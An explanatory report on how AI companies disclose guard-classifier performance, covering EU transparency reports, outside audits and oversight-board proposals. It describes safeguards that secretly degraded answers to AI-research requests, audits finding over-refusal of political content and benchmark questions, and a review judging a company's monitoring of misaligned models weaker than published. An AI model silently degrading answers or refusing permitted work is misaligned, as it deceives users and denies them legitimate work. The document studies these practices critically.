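The Act requires those European reports to include a section on accuracy. In its report for 2024, OpenAI stated that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the model's average precision across all levels of recall and can't exceed 1. The old model must therefore have scored 0.70 or less, but the new one could have scored 0.99 or 0.50. OpenAI gave no error rate alongside this figure. It was more informative about languages, reporting that the new model did better in each of ten languages, including Vietnamese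 and Polish, than the old one had done in English.

The accuracy section covered automated checks on GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. The Act defines content moderation as action against content "provided by recipients of the service", meaning users. A request to a chatbot fits that definition, but the model's answer arguably doesn't, so providers may not have to report the error rate of an output classifier.

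OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* leaves the figures to standard spreadsheets and covers automated tools in two sentences. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of its Claude.ai service that fall under the Act, and the company notes that the EU's forms don't always suit such a service.

AI companies publish error rates for guard classifiers mostly in research papers, launch announcements and system cards. Anthropic, for example, published the miss rate for its coding-agent classifier in an engineering article. These publications often explain a test in more detail than a social-media platform's transparency report would. But the company chooses when to publish and what to count as an error, so outsiders can't follow one measure from year to year as they can with Meta's prevalence figures.

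### Whether the Act applies to ChatGPT

Part of ChatGPT now comes under the Act's strictest rules. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being and elections. The basic reporting duties already applied, which is why OpenAI had published reports for 2024 and 2025.

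The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many chats never search the web, and that it is unclear how far the extra duties cover those chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. If regulators disagree, OpenAI could report its accuracy for search in 24 languages but publish nothing comparable about the classifiers that screen ordinary chats.

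According to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to come under these rules. The designation will also let vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and it requires an independent auditor to check OpenAI's compliance every year. OpenAI will pay the auditor, as platforms pay theirs, which gives the auditor some reason to avoid a harsh verdict.

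A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that a system works. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, about self-harm and eating disorders. They then used OpenAI's form for European users to report harmful replies. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* states the main finding in its title. The test was small, with one account on one day, but a count of complaints received would not have revealed the problem.

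### The safeguards that Anthropic hid

Anthropic disclosed the most controversial part of its guard layer for Claude Fable 5 in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. When the safeguards detected requests about frontier AI development, such as building systems to train large models, they would make the model's answers worse without telling the user. They would openly send requests about biology or cybersecurity to a weaker model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

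AI researchers found the paragraph within hours of the release on June 9, 2026. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for the same research it was obstructing elsewhere.

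By the next day, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguards visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said hidden safeguards can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with "very few false positives". Under the new arrangement, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and software that called the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Fortune's follow-up, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), described these as limits imposed for national security.

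The argument for secrecy has some force, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. An attacker who gets a poor answer can't be sure whether the guard or the model is responsible. But honest users can't tell either, so a researcher might build on deliberately weakened code or report the model's poor result as a finding. Nobody could have complained about a mistaken flag, so Anthropic lost an important check on its claim that there were very few. For a chatbot receiving 100 million requests a day, 0.03% would be 30,000 altered answers.

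Anthropic can keep the classifier's exact boundaries secret and still tell users when it has acted on their requests, as its revised policy does. Social-media users demanded similar notice of "shadow banning", when platforms showed their posts to fewer people without telling them. The Digital Services Act now generally requires platforms to explain this kind of restriction too. Telling users about Anthropic's restriction didn't resolve the objection to the restriction itself, though, and Willison would have preferred the company to drop it altogether.

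### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims by sending requests to its system and recording the answers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used this method on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Testers asked for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it, although the testers were in Australia and the models ran mostly on American servers.

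The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Some models refused to write a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general rule against criticizing named leaders, but wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. When the Board asked for opinions on governments instead, refusal rates did not differ significantly.

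The Board used few prompts and acknowledges that it can't identify the cause. The models may have learned legal warnings from their training text, or a company may have added a restriction deliberately. The test also couldn't distinguish a model's own refusals from those of a filter around it. The Board recommends that companies tell users when a law or government request has affected an answer and publish how they respond to such requests. Only the companies have the records that would show whether governments were involved.

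The way a tester reaches the model can also change the result. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026, *Dual Standards*) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and the programming interfaces that developers use. GPT-4o, one of the judges, classified 18% of responses from each website as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's programming interface and 13% from ChatGPT's.

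With only 100 statements, the difference for ChatGPT could easily be chance. The judges also disagreed widely. A separate classifier found moderation in 82% of website responses and 58% of the others. The language-model judges and the human annotators had low agreement on which response was more heavily moderated (a kappa of at most 0.24). The websites probably moderate more, since both methods suggest this, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap may also come from different instructions to the model rather than a stricter guard.

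Most large audits use the API because software can send thousands of requests through it. Lipphardt and colleagues had to enter every website prompt by hand after the sites blocked their automated tool. An API audit may underestimate how often ordinary users are refused.

Guards can also interfere with evaluations. When Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini to judge moderation, it blocked every request, citing safety. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from the evaluation company Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the guard intervened on about 35% of tasks. Anthropic's coding tool recorded switches to a weaker model in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers could have credited the weaker model's answers to Fable 5.

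Vals AI scored the original Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the guard flagged, the score was 93%. When each refusal counted as a failure, the score was 56%, and the model fell from 2nd place to 94th. The 37-point gap comes from flagged questions that Opus answered correctly, so the guard must have flagged more than a third of the test. Researchers use these exam questions routinely, so the result is some of the clearest outside evidence that the guard over-blocked. Neither score measures the unguarded model, but together they show what users receive with and without the fallback.

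### A review that used unpublished evidence

Outsiders can't answer some questions without access to a company's internal evidence. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

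METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have trusted this part of the guard layer too much, and could not have corrected that by testing the product. METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so the review is better evidence about the monitoring than about the overall danger.

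Readers have to trust METR's description of material they can't see. But publishing examples of failed monitoring could help people exploit the same weaknesses, so a reviewer with private access may be the best available check. The public can judge such a review better if the reviewer explains what it saw, what the company withheld and who could change the review before it was published.

### An oversight board for AI companies

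Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, propose permanent institutions instead of occasional reviews in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They want AI companies to create independent bodies whose funding the companies can't withdraw and whose members they can't dismiss without cause. Each body would judge specific decisions against published standards and give its reasons. Some rulings would bind the company, and the company would have to respond publicly to the rest.

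Yoshino and Lemos consider Anthropic's existing arrangements insufficient. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the board, had not published its governing agreement when they wrote in July, and shareholders could override it in some circumstances. Anthropic has also published a constitution for Claude, but users have no independent body to turn to if they think the company has ignored it.

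The Oversight Board's record gives mixed support to the proposal. Since 2020 it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. A single case can improve a rule that affects many posts. The Board's advice on breast cancer images, for example, changed how Instagram handled thousands of them. But a board can't correct most individual errors, because it decides too few cases. The Oversight Board has averaged roughly one decision every eleven days over about six years, while Anthropic alone overturned 42,000 bans in six months.

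Critics also object that Meta funds the Board, through a trust, and decides which subjects it may rule on. Meta didn't need the Board's approval to rewrite its hate speech rules in January 2025. In April, the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and published no assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board could not reverse the changes, even though they affected more people than the decisions it did control.

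Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body, certified under the Digital Services Act, that hears individual users' complaints about six social-media services. The body covers no AI service, and its decisions don't bind the platforms. A similar body could review cases of users wrongly banned from chatbots, but it would be too slow to help users whose questions are blocked.

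A board for an AI company would be most useful for settling disputes over rules, such as whether a security tester with a signed contract should get the full model. To judge the guard layer's safety, it would need technical staff and the kind of private access that METR had. It would also have to withhold parts of some decisions, which conflicts with the open reasoning that Yoshino and Lemos consider essential.

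### A specimen report

A useful report on a guard layer would include how often the guard acts, how often it is wrong, and what has changed since the last report. Most of this information helps attackers very little, because they already learn from each attempt whether a request gets through.

Recall by language is an exception, because publishing that a guard catches 94% of harmful requests in English and 81% in another named language would show attackers which language to use. Until it fixes the weakness, the company could publish the size of the gap without naming the language and give the full results to an auditor. It can publish false-alarm rates by language, since these carry less risk and matter directly to users.

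The report should also count mistakes separately from harmless requests that the policy deliberately blocks. Counting those requests as real violations would make the guard look more precise than its users find it. The figures in this sample report are invented and cover six months.

| Item | Published entry | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10 billion requests screened, 0.06% flagged | Scores and thresholds |
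| Interface | 0.08% flagged in the app, 0.05% through the programming interface | Nothing |
| Response | 90% of flagged requests fell back to a weaker model and 10% were refused, all with notice | Nothing |
| Sample of 2,000 flags | 12% violations, 38% harmless requests stopped by policy, 50% mistakes, with a margin of about 2 points for the last figure | The users' requests |
| Mistaken flags per 10,000 requests | English 2.8, Hindi 4, Amharic 9 | Nothing |
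| Recall on a fixed test set | 94% in English, 13 points lower in the weakest language | Test items, the language's name and results for each kind of attack |
| Complaints about blocks | 40,000 received, 12,000 reviewed, 7,200 upheld | Users' identities and conversations |
| Account bans | 300,000 in total, 60,000 of them for misuse; 9,000 appeals, 900 successful | Methods for detecting fake accounts |
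| Changes | Version 15, October 2: narrower chemistry rule, 40% fewer chemistry flags, recall unchanged on the test set | Attacks that still work |
| Outside review | The reviewer's name, funding, access and disagreements with the company | Evidence that would reveal a working attack |
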